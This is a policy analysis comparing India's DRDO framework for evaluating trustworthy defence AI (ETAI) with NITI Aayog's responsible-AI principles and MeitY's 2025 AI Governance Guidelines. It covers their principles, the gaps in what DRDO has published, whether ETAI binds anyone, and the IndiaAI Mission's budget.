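# India's ETAI Framework for Defence AI Compared with Its Civilian Responsible AI Principles

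## What the ETAI framework is and how much of it is public

The Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework is a set of principles, criteria and technical guidelines for judging whether AI built for India's armed forces deserves trust. The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, launched it in New Delhi on 17 October 2024.

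Civilian AI policy comes from other parts of the government. NITI Aayog, a government think tank that advises but does not regulate, wrote the national AI strategy of 2018 and a set of principles for responsible AI in 2021. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) now leads on civilian AI and issued the India AI Governance Guidelines in 2025 under the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees).

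| Date | Body | Document or event |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | NITI Aayog | National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence |
| 2021 | NITI Aayog | Principles for responsible AI |
| March 2024 | Union Cabinet | Approval of the IndiaAI Mission |
| October 2024 | DRDO | ETAI Framework and Guidelines |
| 2025 | MeitY | India AI Governance Guidelines |
| February 2026 | DRDO | First-hand account of guidelines on verifying and validating AI |
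| March 2026 | Parliamentary committee | Report on AI, with a chapter of defence evidence |

Two bodies steer AI work in the Ministry of Defence. The Defence AI Council, chaired by the Defence Minister, gives the armed forces guidance and structural support, according to a ministerial reply in India Strategic's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology*. The Defence AI Project Agency, under the secretary for defence production, works with the service headquarters and state-owned defence companies to find uses for AI and start projects. HQ IDS, the joint staff of the three services, also has a policy paper on adopting AI. Bose reviews it in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

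DRDO had already issued an AI framework and guidelines for its own projects before ETAI, according to the same reply to parliament by Ajay Bhatt, a junior defence minister. Daily Excelsior's *Artificial Intelligence roadmap for all defence PSUs put in place* dates the reply to Monday 1 August, which fits the 2022 calendar. It is unclear whether ETAI replaced the earlier document or adds to it.

The military framework uses the word "trustworthy" where NITI Aayog uses "responsible". AI is trustworthy if someone has shown that it has stated properties, such as reliability and security, and responsible if people design and use it in line with stated duties to those it affects. For example, DRDO has built a system that recognises faces under disguise and alerts guards to intruders. An evaluator could call it trustworthy after showing that it matches faces accurately and resists tampering, even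 if no one had asked what a wrongly flagged visitor can do about the error, which a test of responsibility would ask first.

The choice of word suggests little beyond a difference in emphasis, because officials do not strictly separate the two words. India has told the United Nations that it is committed to responsible AI in the military domain, and MeitY's mission has a component called "Safe & Trusted AI" that funds "Responsible AI" projects.

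### Principles, criteria and measures

Most of what outsiders know about ETAI comes from one press release, DRDO's *Framework & Guidelines to integrate Trustworthy AI into critical defence operations unveiled* (2024). General Anil Chauhan, the Chief of Defence Staff and India's most senior military officer, launched the framework with Samir V Kamat, the chairman of DRDO. Chauhan congratulated the Scientific Analysis Group, which DRDO (2026) lists among its Delhi laboratories, for developing it. This group's role is slightly unexpected because DRDO has two laboratories that specialise in AI, the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics and a young scientists' laboratory called DYSL-AI, and the press release mentions neither. Chauhan emphasised security, saying that AI systems must work as intended and withstand an adversary's attacks.

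ETAI has five principles:

- reliability and robustness
- safety and security
- transparency
- fairness
- privacy

DRDO listed them in its announcement but did not define them. In ordinary engineering usage, a reliable system performs consistently under the conditions its designers expected, and a robust one keeps working when its inputs are unusual, degraded or hostile. Safety concerns accidental harm, and security concerns tampering or theft. Transparency means people can find out how a system reached its output. A fair system does not make more unjustified errors about some groups than about others, and a private one protects personal data. ETAI's definitions may be narrower or quite different.

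Officials have partly explained what the early items on this list mean for the military. Kamat said that reliability and robustness were essential to prevent mission failures and unintended consequences, and that future operations would need AI that is reliable, robust, transparent and safe. He left out fairness and privacy. The Ministry of Defence later gave parliament a version of the list that included fairness but not privacy. These omissions may just be abbreviation, but fairness and privacy are also the principles whose military meaning is least obvious. The single word "privacy" could cover soldiers' health records, since DRDO is developing a model for troops' nutrition and metabolic health, or civilians filmed incidentally by border cameras, or both.

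Under these principles, the framework sets criteria for each evaluation, and the accompanying guidelines give measures that developers should build into the AI pipeline to meet those criteria. DRDO's announcement did not include the actual criteria or measures, so the example here is invented. Under the principle of robustness, a criterion might require a system that spots vehicles in drone footage to stay accurate in haze and snow. The matching measures might tell the developer to collect footage in bad weather, train on some of it and keep the rest for testing. An evaluator would then have something more specific to check than "robustness".

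The pipeline is the sequence of steps from gathering and labelling data, through training and testing, to use in the field. Attaching measures to its stages can help catch problems that a single inspection at the end could easily miss. In its evidence to parliament, the defence side named three kinds of adversarial attack: evasion, poisoning and information extraction. In an evasion attack, the enemy alters the input to a working system, for instance by painting a vehicle so that the software misidentifies it. In a poisoning attack, someone corrupts the training data, and the resulting model can pass ordinary tests and fail only on the input the attacker chose. Information extraction means querying a finished model repeatedly to recover its training data or details of its inner workings, a leak that accuracy tests would not reveal.

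### Risk grading and the missing text

At the launch, Suma Varughese, the DRDO director general for microelectronics, computing and cyber systems, called ETAI a "risk-based assessment framework" made for defence, but said it would suit other sectors equally well. In general, a risk-based assessment matches the amount of scrutiny to the harm a system could do. The assessor works out what the system is for and how it could fail, then estimates how likely each failure is and how bad its consequences would be. These estimates determine the system's grade, and higher grades carry stricter requirements, such as more testing, more senior approval or a human check on every output.

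None of the official descriptions shows how ETAI does this. They omit the number of grades, the scale for severity and who assigns the grade. This is a large gap because DRDO's AI work includes avalanche forecasts for the Himalaya, a portable translator from Mandarin into Hindi and English, and target recognition for torpedoes and underwater mines. Any sensible scheme would treat the torpedo more strictly than the forecast, but cases between them, such as the translator, are harder to grade. A mistranslated intercept can lead to a strike, just as a faulty targeting system can. Whether the translator counts as low-risk depends on whether the assessor grades the tool or the decision it feeds, and outsiders can't tell which approach ETAI takes.

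The full text would presumably answer such questions, but no public copy of the framework or its guidelines appears to be available. The secondary accounts do not supply the missing detail. IndiaAI, the government's civilian AI portal, reproduced the press release almost word for word. *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Gowri, 2025), an article from the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies, describes ETAI's five principles and its structured criteria, citing the IndiaAI summary. The three accounts therefore amount to a single source, and even a specialist in Indian defence AI seems to have worked from the press release.

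A defence ministry might withhold the detail because an adversary could use a published list of robustness tests to work out what they leave out. This reason is much weaker for the definitions of the principles or the outline of the risk grades, which would reveal little about any particular weapon. DRDO has not publicly given secrecy as its reason, so this is only a guess at its motive.

India gave a separate first-hand description of the framework in its *UNSG Submission*, an undated statement to the UN Secretary-General on military AI, filed with papers from 2025. The submission lists the same five principles and no criteria. It says India "is developing" the framework, although DRDO had launched it in October 2024. The drafter may have reused older text or regarded ETAI as unfinished. The government also described the principles there as a foundation for further discussion on regulating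 military AI, rather than as rules already in force.

The submission also includes commitments to human oversight and legality, neither of which is among ETAI's five principles. India wrote that human judgement and oversight are essential in military AI, and that the law of armed conflict continues to apply in full, including its rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants and on proportionate force. ETAI's criteria may well cover both commitments under safety or transparency. On the public evidence, though, they are commitments of the Indian state separate from ETAI, and nothing published shows that evaluators must check for them.

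### What the defence ministry told parliament

*Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, gives the fullest official account of the setting in which ETAI operates. Representatives of the Ministry of Defence and DRDO appeared before the committee in June 2025, and the committee presented its report on 30 March 2026. The defence chapter consists mostly of the ministry's replies to members' questions.

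The chapter mentions ETAI only briefly. The ministry listed it among its plans for countering the problems of military AI, as an evaluation framework already "developed & released in Oct 2024". It listed human oversight in critical operations and the logging and monitoring of systems after deployment as separate items. Elsewhere, the chapter says DRDO is developing a "framework, toolkit and methodology" for trustworthiness, which may explain the present tense in the UN submission. The written framework could be complete while the software tools for applying it are still being developed, though the ministry did not say this.

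The ministry listed several problems that an ETAI assessment would have to deal with. Military data is fragmented, unstandardised and often classified, which limits training. A shortage of digitised data makes models unreliable outside the laboratory. Older tanks, aircraft and artillery were not designed to accommodate AI. The ministry also raised ethical concerns about opaque decision-making and about people relying on a system so heavily that human judgement and accountability diminish.

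The data shortage matters for evaluation as much as for training. To test how a model behaves in a Himalayan winter, an evaluator needs footage from those conditions that the developer has not already used. If that footage is scarce or inaccessible in another service's archive, the evaluator has to test on whatever the developer had, and a good score is then weak evidence of how the model will perform in the field. Requiring robustness in a framework does not provide the data needed to demonstrate it. The ministry seems to recognise the difficulty, since it asked for a classified data and computing backbone for defence and for changes to government financial rules so that teams could create datasets in volume.

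The ministry's most striking answer concerned lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. It praised their military advantages, including fewer casualties among its own soldiers, but conceded that techniques based on machine learning are "not amenable for verified decision making" and so are likely to produce unintended outcomes. It saw more promise in semi-automatic control, in which the AI makes recommendations. This is a frank admission, since the ministry says its own companies and research partners are doing research and development on such weapons. If nobody can verify a learned system's decisions in advance, a favourable ETAI assessment could only mean that the system did well in the tests that evaluators thought to run.

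### The guidelines on verification and validation

DRDO has another document that is directly relevant to that problem. On 17 February 2026, during the India-AI Impact Summit, DRDO director general Chandrika Kaushik told the news agency ANI that the organisation had developed two frameworks (ANI report in Lokmat Times, *Cannot afford to depend on AI models coming from abroad*, 2026). Kaushik described ETAI as a way to build resilience into AI-enabled systems. The other framework gives developers guidelines for validating and verifying their AI.

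Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. Suppose the specification for a perimeter camera calls for a certain detection rate on a fixed set of test videos. Engineers verify the camera by running it on those videos. They validate it by finding out whether sentries at a real post catch more intruders with it. A camera that meets its specification can still fail validation if stray animals trigger so many alarms that the sentries switch it off. With conventional software, engineers can also trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. They can't do this with a learned model, because its behaviour comes from its training data, so testers have to infer how it will act from a sample of cases.

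It is unclear how this document relates to ETAI. The agency's report doesn't give the document's title, date or contents. ETAI already has two parts, a framework and a set of guidelines. In 2024 DRDO described them as a structured approach for developers and evaluators, which is close to the wording about Kaushik's other framework. She may have been describing a new document, or the agency's reporter may have mistaken ETAI's two parts for two separate frameworks. A plain reading of the report suggests a separate document, and the rest of this comparison treats it as separate, though a published title would settle the question.

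### Whether ETAI binds anyone

No statute appears to give ETAI legal force. The Ministry of Home Affairs told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that India had not yet enacted a law specifically on AI. DRDO's launch announcement cites no legal power and mentions no penalty. When the Ministry of Defence told the committee what India's defence AI needed, it recommended adopting frameworks for trustworthy AI, "ETAI Framework or other", which suggests that ETAI is not compulsory.

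Even without a statute, the defence ministry could make ETAI binding on its suppliers by writing it into contracts, acceptance trials or certificates of fitness for use, since it is the sole customer for most of what they make. Gowri notes that the Defence Acquisition Procedure, the rulebook for military purchases, has a chapter on software-heavy projects that expressly covers AI, but Gowri does not connect that chapter with ETAI. It is unclear whether any tenders or trials already require an ETAI assessment.

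After ETAI's release, the ministry listed test and evaluation standards for AI and autonomy, and national ranges for running the tests, among the policy changes it called essential. ETAI had evidently not met that need by itself, so any assessments under it have probably had to rely on methods that differ from one laboratory or project to the next.

Military aviation has a firmer arrangement, in which engineers know which standard applies and which body will examine their evidence. DRDO has a Centre for Military Airworthiness and Certification, and in April 2026 its staff joined a course on radar software that covered DO-178C and DO-254, the established standards for airborne software and electronics. For ETAI, DRDO has not publicly said who the evaluators are or what happens if a system fails.

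Gowri argues that India has the institutions to govern defence AI but lacks "explicit, enforceable regulatory mechanisms". In Gowri's account, implementation depends on each organisation's internal practices instead of on legislation. Those who ignore the rules face no consequences, and the absence of statutory penalties weakens deterrence. Shortages of money and skilled staff worsen these problems. Gowri recommends clear rules that balance innovation and control, and repeated assessment after deployment to catch faults that earlier tests missed.

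Varughese said at the launch that DRDO would play a key role in implementing ETAI and promised all the support it needed. There is a reasonable case for relying on DRDO. The developers are often its own laboratories, the users are the armed forces, and both answer to the same minister. An internal order can reach them faster than an act of parliament, and fining a government laboratory would mostly move public money from one part of government to another. Gowri's evidence is also limited. The article gives no example of a project that disregarded ETAI, and it acknowledges that its foreign models, including the European Union's AI Act and Brazil's mandatory impact assessments, do not deal directly with military AI.

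Still, Gowri's main point seems right, and it doesn't depend on fines. DRDO wrote ETAI, has AI cells in all its laboratories, and has taken on much of the work of implementing the framework. Kaushik said in February 2026 that DRDO was putting AI into almost every solution it develops, wherever there was data to analyse, and that AI was reaching the battlefield. An organisation in that position has good reason to want reliable systems, but it also has deadlines to meet and projects to defend. An evaluator outside the project team with the authority to stop a system from entering service would make the official case convincing. DRDO may have given someone that authority in the unpublished guidelines, but it hasn't publicly mentioned such a person.

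## NITI Aayog's 2018 strategy and 2021 principles beside ETAI

NITI Aayog published its AI documents in full, so anyone can check the wording of its principles, which outsiders can't do with ETAI. The first, the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, was a June 2018 discussion paper that followed a mandate in that year's budget speech. Its slogan, "AI for All", meant that India should judge AI more by its social benefits than by the revenue it brings in. NITI Aayog also wanted India to be an "AI garage", where companies would solve Indian problems and then take their products to other developing countries.

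The strategy has five priority sectors: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and smart mobility and transportation. NITI Aayog chose them because it thought private companies acting alone would not produce the social benefits it wanted. For example, India had over a million new cancer cases a year and fewer than 500 expert cancer pathologists. Software that helped general pathologists read slides could fill part of that gap.

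### Defence in the 2018 strategy

Defence is not one of the strategy's five sectors, though NITI Aayog's survey of other countries did include the US Department of Defense's spending of over $2.4 billion on AI-related technology in 2017. *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, a response to the strategy from the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian policy group, called defence's omission worrying because India was chairing the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons at the time. Firstpost's *NITI Aayog's paper on AI is a good first step* reported that an earlier government task force on AI had included national security among its focus areas.

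The most likely explanation is that the Ministry of Defence had set up its own task force. In the order creating it, quoted in the defence magazine FORCE, officials called AI "essentially a dual use technology" that could drive economic growth and also provide military superiority. A member of the defence task force, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2018), suggested that its existence might explain why the civilian task force gave national security such cursory treatment, but still wanted more discussion because military AI depends on close relations with private companies. Defence also fits poorly with NITI Aayog's reason for choosing sectors, because the state already buys most of what defence companies make.

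According to Nandi (2025), the defence task force outlined a roadmap for the sector, and state-owned defence manufacturers received their own roadmaps for AI products. Civilian and military policy were therefore separate six years before ETAI. Some analysts want to bring the two together. NatStrat's *India's AI Gambit* proposes a national AI council under the Prime Minister that would include both DRDO and MeitY.

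### Ethics, privacy and security in the 2018 strategy

In its 2018 strategy, NITI Aayog suggested that a consortium of ethics councils "can be set up" at the research centres it was proposing. The councils would define standard practice and monitor whether the centres adopted it. This recommendation from an advisory body covered the centres' AI work in general, without singling out dual-use systems. Some later accounts wrongly credit the strategy with mandating ethical review boards for such systems.

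In its tentative chapter on ethics, privacy and security, NITI Aayog recommended identifying biases case by case until better techniques arrived. It preferred giving users explanations they could understand over releasing code. It also wanted a data protection law, backed by sector-specific rules, to protect privacy.

The 2018 strategy's discussion of security is mostly about who pays when AI causes harm. It proposes that developers be liable only if they were negligent, with some legal protection for those who took proper steps to design, test and monitor a product. Each party would pay in proportion to its responsibility, and nobody could sue over harm that had not yet happened. General Chauhan, by contrast, used "security" at ETAI's launch to mean withstanding an adversary's attacks.

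### The seven principles of 2021

NITI Aayog turned these ideas into principles in its *Approach Document for India Part 1*, published in February 2021. It divided the problems into two groups. System considerations arise from the design and deployment of a particular system and affect the people subject to its decisions. They include opaque decisions, bias, wrongful exclusion from benefits, unclear accountability, and risks to privacy and security. Societal considerations arise from the spread of AI in general, and NITI Aayog discussed two, job losses and malicious psychological profiling.

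The seven principles, with their main requirements, are:

1. Safety and reliability: AI should work "reliably as intended", with monitoring throughout its life and compensation for unexpected harm.
2. Equality: AI must treat people equally when their circumstances are the same in ways relevant to the decision.
3. Inclusivity and non-discrimination: AI should not deny a qualified person an opportunity because of identity, deepen divisions such as caste and religion, or unfairly exclude people from services.
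4. Privacy and security: AI should protect the data used to train it, and only authorised people should have access.
5. Transparency: developers should record how a system works and open it to "external scrutiny and audit to the extent possible".
6. Accountability: everyone involved in design, development and deployment must answer for their actions, assess risks, arrange audits and provide a way to complain.
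7. Protection and reinforcement of positive human values: AI should promote such values and not disturb "social harmony in community relationships".

NITI Aayog derived the principles from the Constitution by matching its concerns about AI to existing rights. Article 14 guarantees equality before the law, and Articles 15 and 16 prohibit discrimination. Article 21 protects life and liberty, and the Supreme Court has held that this includes privacy. NITI Aayog also relied on the court's doctrine of constitutional morality, under which the Constitution's values prevail over the majority's moral views. The seventh principle is in tension with that doctrine, since a majority could complain that protecting an unpopular minority disturbs social harmony.

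An appendix contains a self-assessment guide that runs from defining the problem, through data collection and training, to monitoring after deployment. At the evaluation stage, for instance, developers should calculate error rates for different groups of people and test the system on particularly difficult cases. The guide is probably the closest public counterpart to ETAI's unpublished measures for the AI pipeline, though it is voluntary.

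### Putting the principles into practice

In Part 2 of *Approach Document for India*, which NITI Aayog published in August 2021, Satish and Syal proposed ways to apply the principles. They recommended stricter regulation as the potential for harm rises. Companies could regulate themselves for low-risk uses. Where the risk is unclear, regulators could use a sandbox, a controlled trial in which they watch a product's effects before allowing wider use. The government could require responsible AI practices for high-risk systems and for any AI it buys.

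Existing regulators, such as those for finance, would stay in charge of their sectors. A new Council for Ethics and Technology would advise them, keep the principles up to date and try to prevent contradictory rules. Satish and Syal included a national security expert among its proposed members. The draft, NITI Aayog's *Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll*, on which comments closed in January 2021, did not include that seat. The seat is the clearest opening for defence in the 2021 documents. Their acknowledgements list several ministries and regulators but not the Ministry of Defence.

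The final text was weaker than the draft on government purchases. In the draft, an ethical committee could review an AI system, recommend whether to approve it, and be accountable for its compliance throughout its life. Satish and Syal replaced this with expert advisory committees that agencies might form depending on the project, and warned against adding regulatory layers. Their concern about delay was reasonable, but the change removed the closest equivalent to an independent evaluator, which ETAI also seems to lack.

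In a 2022 paper on facial recognition, NITI Aayog applied the principles to DigiYatra, which lets air passengers who sign up pass airport checkpoints by face scan instead of showing documents. At an airport gate, reliability means matching faces accurately, and non-discrimination means not rejecting some groups more often than others. Privacy requires limits on who can see the face data, and accountability requires that wrongly rejected passengers have someone to complain to. DRDO's system for recognising disguised faces relies on similar technology, but an intruder at a military perimeter, unlike a DigiYatra passenger, has not agreed to be scanned.

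### The Centre for Internet and Society's comments

The Centre for Internet and Society also commented on the July 2020 draft of Part 1. In *Comments on the Working Document*, Mohandas, Basu and Tandon praised NITI Aayog for grounding its principles in constitutional rights rather than in vaguer talk of ethics. They thought avoiding harm was too limited a goal and wanted designers to enable fundamental rights. The final Part 1 uses very similar wording, basing its principles on ensuring that AI systems are designed "in a manner that enables fundamental rights". This suggests the comment had some influence, but NITI Aayog consulted many people and did not say whose advice it took.

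Other comments had less visible effect. Mohandas and colleagues found the distinction between direct and indirect impacts unclear, but NITI Aayog kept it. They also asked for a moratorium on uses with high potential for harm and poorly understood effects, including in policing and the courts. Part 2 includes no moratorium and instead favours sandboxes and controlled deployments for uncertain risks.

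Their most useful point for a comparison with ETAI was that NITI Aayog's draft did not distinguish a system's users from the people it affects. The user of a predictive policing system, for example, is a police officer, but the people it affects are those whom the police stop or watch. The final Part 1 improves on this by listing "people affected by the decisions" separately from users among those who may need an explanation.

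### Matching the two lists

The table compares the principles by name and by the published civilian wording.

| ETAI principle | Closest civilian principle (2021) | Extent of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and robustness | Safety and reliability | Both include reliability; no civilian principle names robustness |
| Safety and security | Safety and reliability; privacy and security | Both words appear, but civilian "security" refers to data |
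| Transparency | Transparency | Same name; the civilian version includes outside audit |
| Fairness | Equality; inclusivity and non-discrimination | Similar idea under different names |
| Privacy | Privacy and security | Same word |
| None | Accountability | Absent from ETAI's list |
| None | Positive human values | Absent from ETAI's list |

ETAI only partly covers inclusivity. Its fairness principle may well address discrimination, but inclusivity also means making sure that people are not wrongly denied services, and none of ETAI's principles clearly corresponds to that.

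Both lists begin with reliability, but ETAI continues with safety and security, while NITI Aayog turns to equality and non-discrimination. Neither organisation has said that the order is a ranking. ETAI also gives robustness more prominence than NITI Aayog does. NITI Aayog described an adversarial attack in which a little added noise led a model to label a panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, but it discussed such attacks as a background risk, and its principle on security mentions only data and access.

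A reasonable explanation for the absence of accountability is that ETAI is a framework for assessing systems, and an evaluator can measure a system's detection rate but not whether a commander will answer for a mistake. The armed forces also have a chain of command and military courts for that purpose. However, any assessment should cover the technical side of accountability, because if a targeting system keeps no record of what it recommended and who approved it, investigators may never find out whether the operator or the software was at fault. ETAI's unpublished criteria may require such records, perhaps under transparency.

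### Who benefits from fairness, transparency and privacy

DRDO has not published ETAI's definitions, so any account of what ETAI means by the terms it shares with NITI Aayog's principles is inference. The main reason to expect the meanings to differ is that NITI Aayog's principles rest on constitutional rights, which provide a weaker basis in military settings. Article 33 of the Constitution allows Parliament to restrict the fundamental rights of members of the armed forces. Article 14 protects people within India's territory, so it offers little to an enemy soldier or a villager across the border.

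Fairness towards a soldier could mean that a medical model works as well for women as for men. Fairness towards a bystander could mean that a surveillance system does not mistake people in local dress for fighters more often than it mistakes others. Fairness towards an enemy fighter is harder to define, since the law of armed conflict lets a force attack enemy fighters because of who they are, although it protects those who surrender. An evaluator who tested only for equal treatment among soldiers could call a system fair and miss the errors most likely to kill civilians.

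Transparency probably differs most between the two frameworks. NITI Aayog wanted systems that outsiders could audit and explanations that affected people could understand. A military version might only require that the operator can see why the software flagged a vehicle and that a commander can review the decision later. Telling adversaries how the system works would help them avoid detection.

The civilian privacy principle is narrow because it refers to data used for training. It would protect soldiers' health records if DRDO trained a model on them, but would protect a villager filmed by a border camera only if the footage became training data. In ETAI, privacy could mean little more than controlling access to files, which protects military secrets as well as people.

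These differences only partly match the division between civilian and military AI, because the police also use AI on people who did not choose it and may never learn of it. A predictive policing tool falls under the civilian principles but raises some of the same problems as a border camera.

### Would ETAI suit other sectors equally well?

Varughese's claim that ETAI would suit other sectors equally well is most plausible for the technical measures. A method for checking whether altered images fool a drone's vision software could also be used to test software that reads X-rays. The five principles are general enough to apply to a hospital or a bank too, but they leave out accountability, which both would need. Satish and Syal give another reason for doubt, arguing that no single approach to regulation can fit every use when the risks depend on the context.

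NITI Aayog describes how India's public health insurance scheme, PM-JAY, uses AI to flag possibly fraudulent claims. When the system flags a case, state investigators receive the reasons and look into them. The patient is still treated without delay, and the hospital is paid once the investigators have resolved their queries. The contract discourages false alarms by tying part of the developer's payment to how many of the flagged cases are real fraud.

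An evaluator using ETAI's five principles could check the model's accuracy, resistance to tampering, error rates for different groups and handling of medical data. But the most important safeguard is the health authority's decision to treat patients regardless of what the software finds. The model could do well on all those checks even in a scheme that turned away every patient it flagged. ETAI's safety criteria might require evaluators to consider what happens after an error, but nothing public shows that they do.

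NITI Aayog's principles would not transfer to defence unchanged either. They call for affordable complaint procedures and outside audits, which an army could offer its own soldiers but hardly an enemy in wartime. They also include too little on deliberate attacks. The phrase "equally well" therefore seems too strong. A hospital could probably use ETAI's robustness measures if DRDO released them, but it would still need its own rules for complaints and compensation.

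## MeitY's 2025 guidelines and the IndiaAI Mission beside ETAI

On 5 November 2025 MeitY released the India AI Governance Guidelines (Press Information Bureau, 2025), now the government's main statement of civilian AI policy. They are a closer match for ETAI than NITI Aayog's principles are, partly because MeitY, unlike NITI Aayog, can turn advice into rules.

A committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, wrote the guidelines after an earlier draft received more than 2,500 comments. Its members included MeitY officials, NITI Aayog fellows, a law firm partner and the co-founder of a software industry think tank, but no one from the Ministry of Defence or DRDO.

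### The seven sutras

The guidelines rest on seven principles, or sutras, which Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *India AI Governance Guidelines*, adapted from the financial sector. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, had set up a committee to write a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence (FREE-AI). That committee published seven sutras for finance in August 2025, and the drafters reworked them to apply to every sector:

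1. Trust is the Foundation: people need to trust the technology, the organisations that build it and the bodies that supervise it.
2. People First: humans should have final control over AI systems as far as possible.
3. Innovation over Restraint: other things being equal, responsible innovation takes priority over caution.
4. Fairness and Equity: developers should design and test systems so that they do not discriminate, including against marginalised communities.
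5. Accountability: responsibility should depend on what each party does, the risk of harm and the care it was expected to take.
6. Understandable by Design: users and regulators should get clear explanations, as far as is technically feasible.
7. Safety, Resilience and Sustainability: systems should be robust, give early warning of problems and use resources sparingly.

The seventh sutra brings the civilian principles closer to ETAI on robustness, which none of NITI Aayog's principles named. Ravindran and colleagues also list data poisoning and adversarial inputs among the risks of AI, two of the three kinds of attack that the defence ministry described to parliament. The two sides now differ on privacy. ETAI names it as a principle, but the sutras do not, because the drafters leave it mostly to data protection law and technical tools. The People First sutra covers human control, which India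 has promised the UN for military AI but left out of ETAI's five principles.

An annexe to the guidelines lists technical standards that could be useful for both civilian and defence AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted international standards on assessing the robustness of neural networks, and is developing others on reliability and on verification and validation. ETAI's evaluators could say publicly that they use these standards without revealing anything about a particular weapon.

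### Existing law and voluntary measures

The guidelines group their recommendations under six pillars: infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions. The first two aim to spread AI more widely through cheaper computing, better data and training. The other four deal with control, where the main decision was that India did not need a separate AI law for now.

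MeitY's 2025 guidelines argued that existing laws already cover many of the harms from AI. For example, prosecutors can use the Information Technology Act and the criminal code against someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake. The guidelines also identified gaps. They recommended reviewing India's ban on prenatal sex determination, because AI models that read medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus. They also said that the legal immunity for companies that merely carry other people's content would probably not protect many AI systems that generate their own.

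For the remaining risks, the guidelines rely mainly on voluntary codes, standards and self-certification. Companies that adopt them might get government recognition, technical help or access to regulatory sandboxes. Those that don't would face pressure from competitors, civil society and parliamentary hearings. The guidelines anticipate that regulators will make some of these measures compulsory as the industry matures.

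The action plan has short-, medium- and long-term stages but no dates. In the short term, the government should set up the new institutions, look for gaps in the law and develop a way of classifying AI risks in India. Common standards, a national database of AI incidents and amendments to existing laws come next, and new laws come last. A government summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), still listed the risk classification as a task in February 2026. DRDO hasn't published ETAI's grades either, so at that point neither the civilian nor the defence framework had a public scale for deciding which systems need the most scrutiny.

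Ravindran and colleagues also favour "techno-legal" measures, which build legal requirements into the software itself. Their main example is DEPA for AI Training, a data-sharing system in which digital consent tokens record what people have agreed to. They warn that privacy tools can make a model perform worse, and that the system has little effect on how anyone uses the model after training. MeitY launched a handbook for the system in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). This approach resembles ETAI's idea of building measures into the AI pipeline, but consent tokens would be of little use for footage of an intruder at a military base.

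### The three bodies and their members

The guidelines give the work of coordination and advice to three bodies:

- The AI Governance Group would coordinate policy across the government, with the Principal Scientific Adviser in the chair.
- The Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise the group on new capabilities, risks and gaps in regulation.
- The AI Safety Institute would test systems, draft standards and represent India in the international network of such institutes.

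Enforcement would stay with existing regulators, such as the Reserve Bank for finance.

The proposed Governance Group includes the ministries of home affairs and external affairs, but not the Ministry of Defence or DRDO. The guidelines describe the list as illustrative, so the government could add a defence seat. The expert committee is to include people with experience in national security, "including law enforcement experts", so it could include someone from the defence side, though this isn't guaranteed.

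The AI Safety Institute was the first of the three to start. The government launched it before the guidelines came out and planned to run it as a hub, with universities and companies taking on projects. The February 2026 summary still listed the Governance Group and the expert committee as recommendations. By April there was an Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group, which *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) described as newly formed. It may be the proposed Governance Group with an economic role added, but the two could be separate. It is unclear whether defence has a seat on the new group, or whether the expert committee was working by late 2026.

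### What the guidelines say about defence

The guidelines do not contain the words "defence", "military", "DRDO" or "ETAI", and they do not explicitly exempt military AI. Their practical advice is for "any person" developing or deploying AI in India, which taken literally includes a defence laboratory. The guidelines clearly suit some software built by such laboratories, such as ATMAN, a tool from DRDO's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics that looks for signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They were probably not written for weapons such as torpedoes, but the text does not distinguish weapons from other uses of AI.

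MeitY's guidelines treat national security mostly as something that other people's AI might threaten. Their examples are disinformation, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and lethal autonomous weapons that endanger public safety and sovereignty. They don't discuss such weapons as something India might build, although the defence ministry has told parliament that its companies and research partners are working on them. The planned incident database would include classified intelligence on AI-enabled attacks, but the guidelines don't specify whether it would also record failures of India's own military systems.

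This division could become awkward at the border. The Border Security Force, which guards much of it, answers to the Ministry of Home Affairs, while the Army answers to the Ministry of Defence. The home ministry told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that drones, facial recognition and AI-based "digital fencing" could help detect infiltration. Similar cameras on the same border could therefore come under different frameworks, and only one of the two ministries has a proposed seat on the civilian Governance Group.

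### Where the IndiaAI Mission's money goes

The guidelines assume that the IndiaAI Mission will supply much of the computing power, data and safety research they call for. MeitY gave the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology this breakdown of the Mission's five-year budget:

| Part of the Mission | Purpose | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Shared AI processors | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
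| Innovation Centre | Indian AI models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Funding for AI startups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | Degrees, fellowships and training labs | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development | AI tools for public problems | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform | Public data ready for AI use | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Safety tools and governance frameworks | 20.46 | 0.2% |
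| Overheads and contingency | Administration | 102.69 | 1.0% |

The Mission budgeted about 223 times as much for computing as for safety, and five times as much for overheads as for safety. The comparison with computing is a little unfair, because processors cost far more than research grants and safety researchers can use the subsidised processors too. But the safety budget is small for the work it has to cover. MeitY planned 25 Indian tools and frameworks for governing AI under it. Dividing the entire budget among them would give each about ₹8 million and leave nothing for the AI Safety Institute, which comes under the same part of the Mission.

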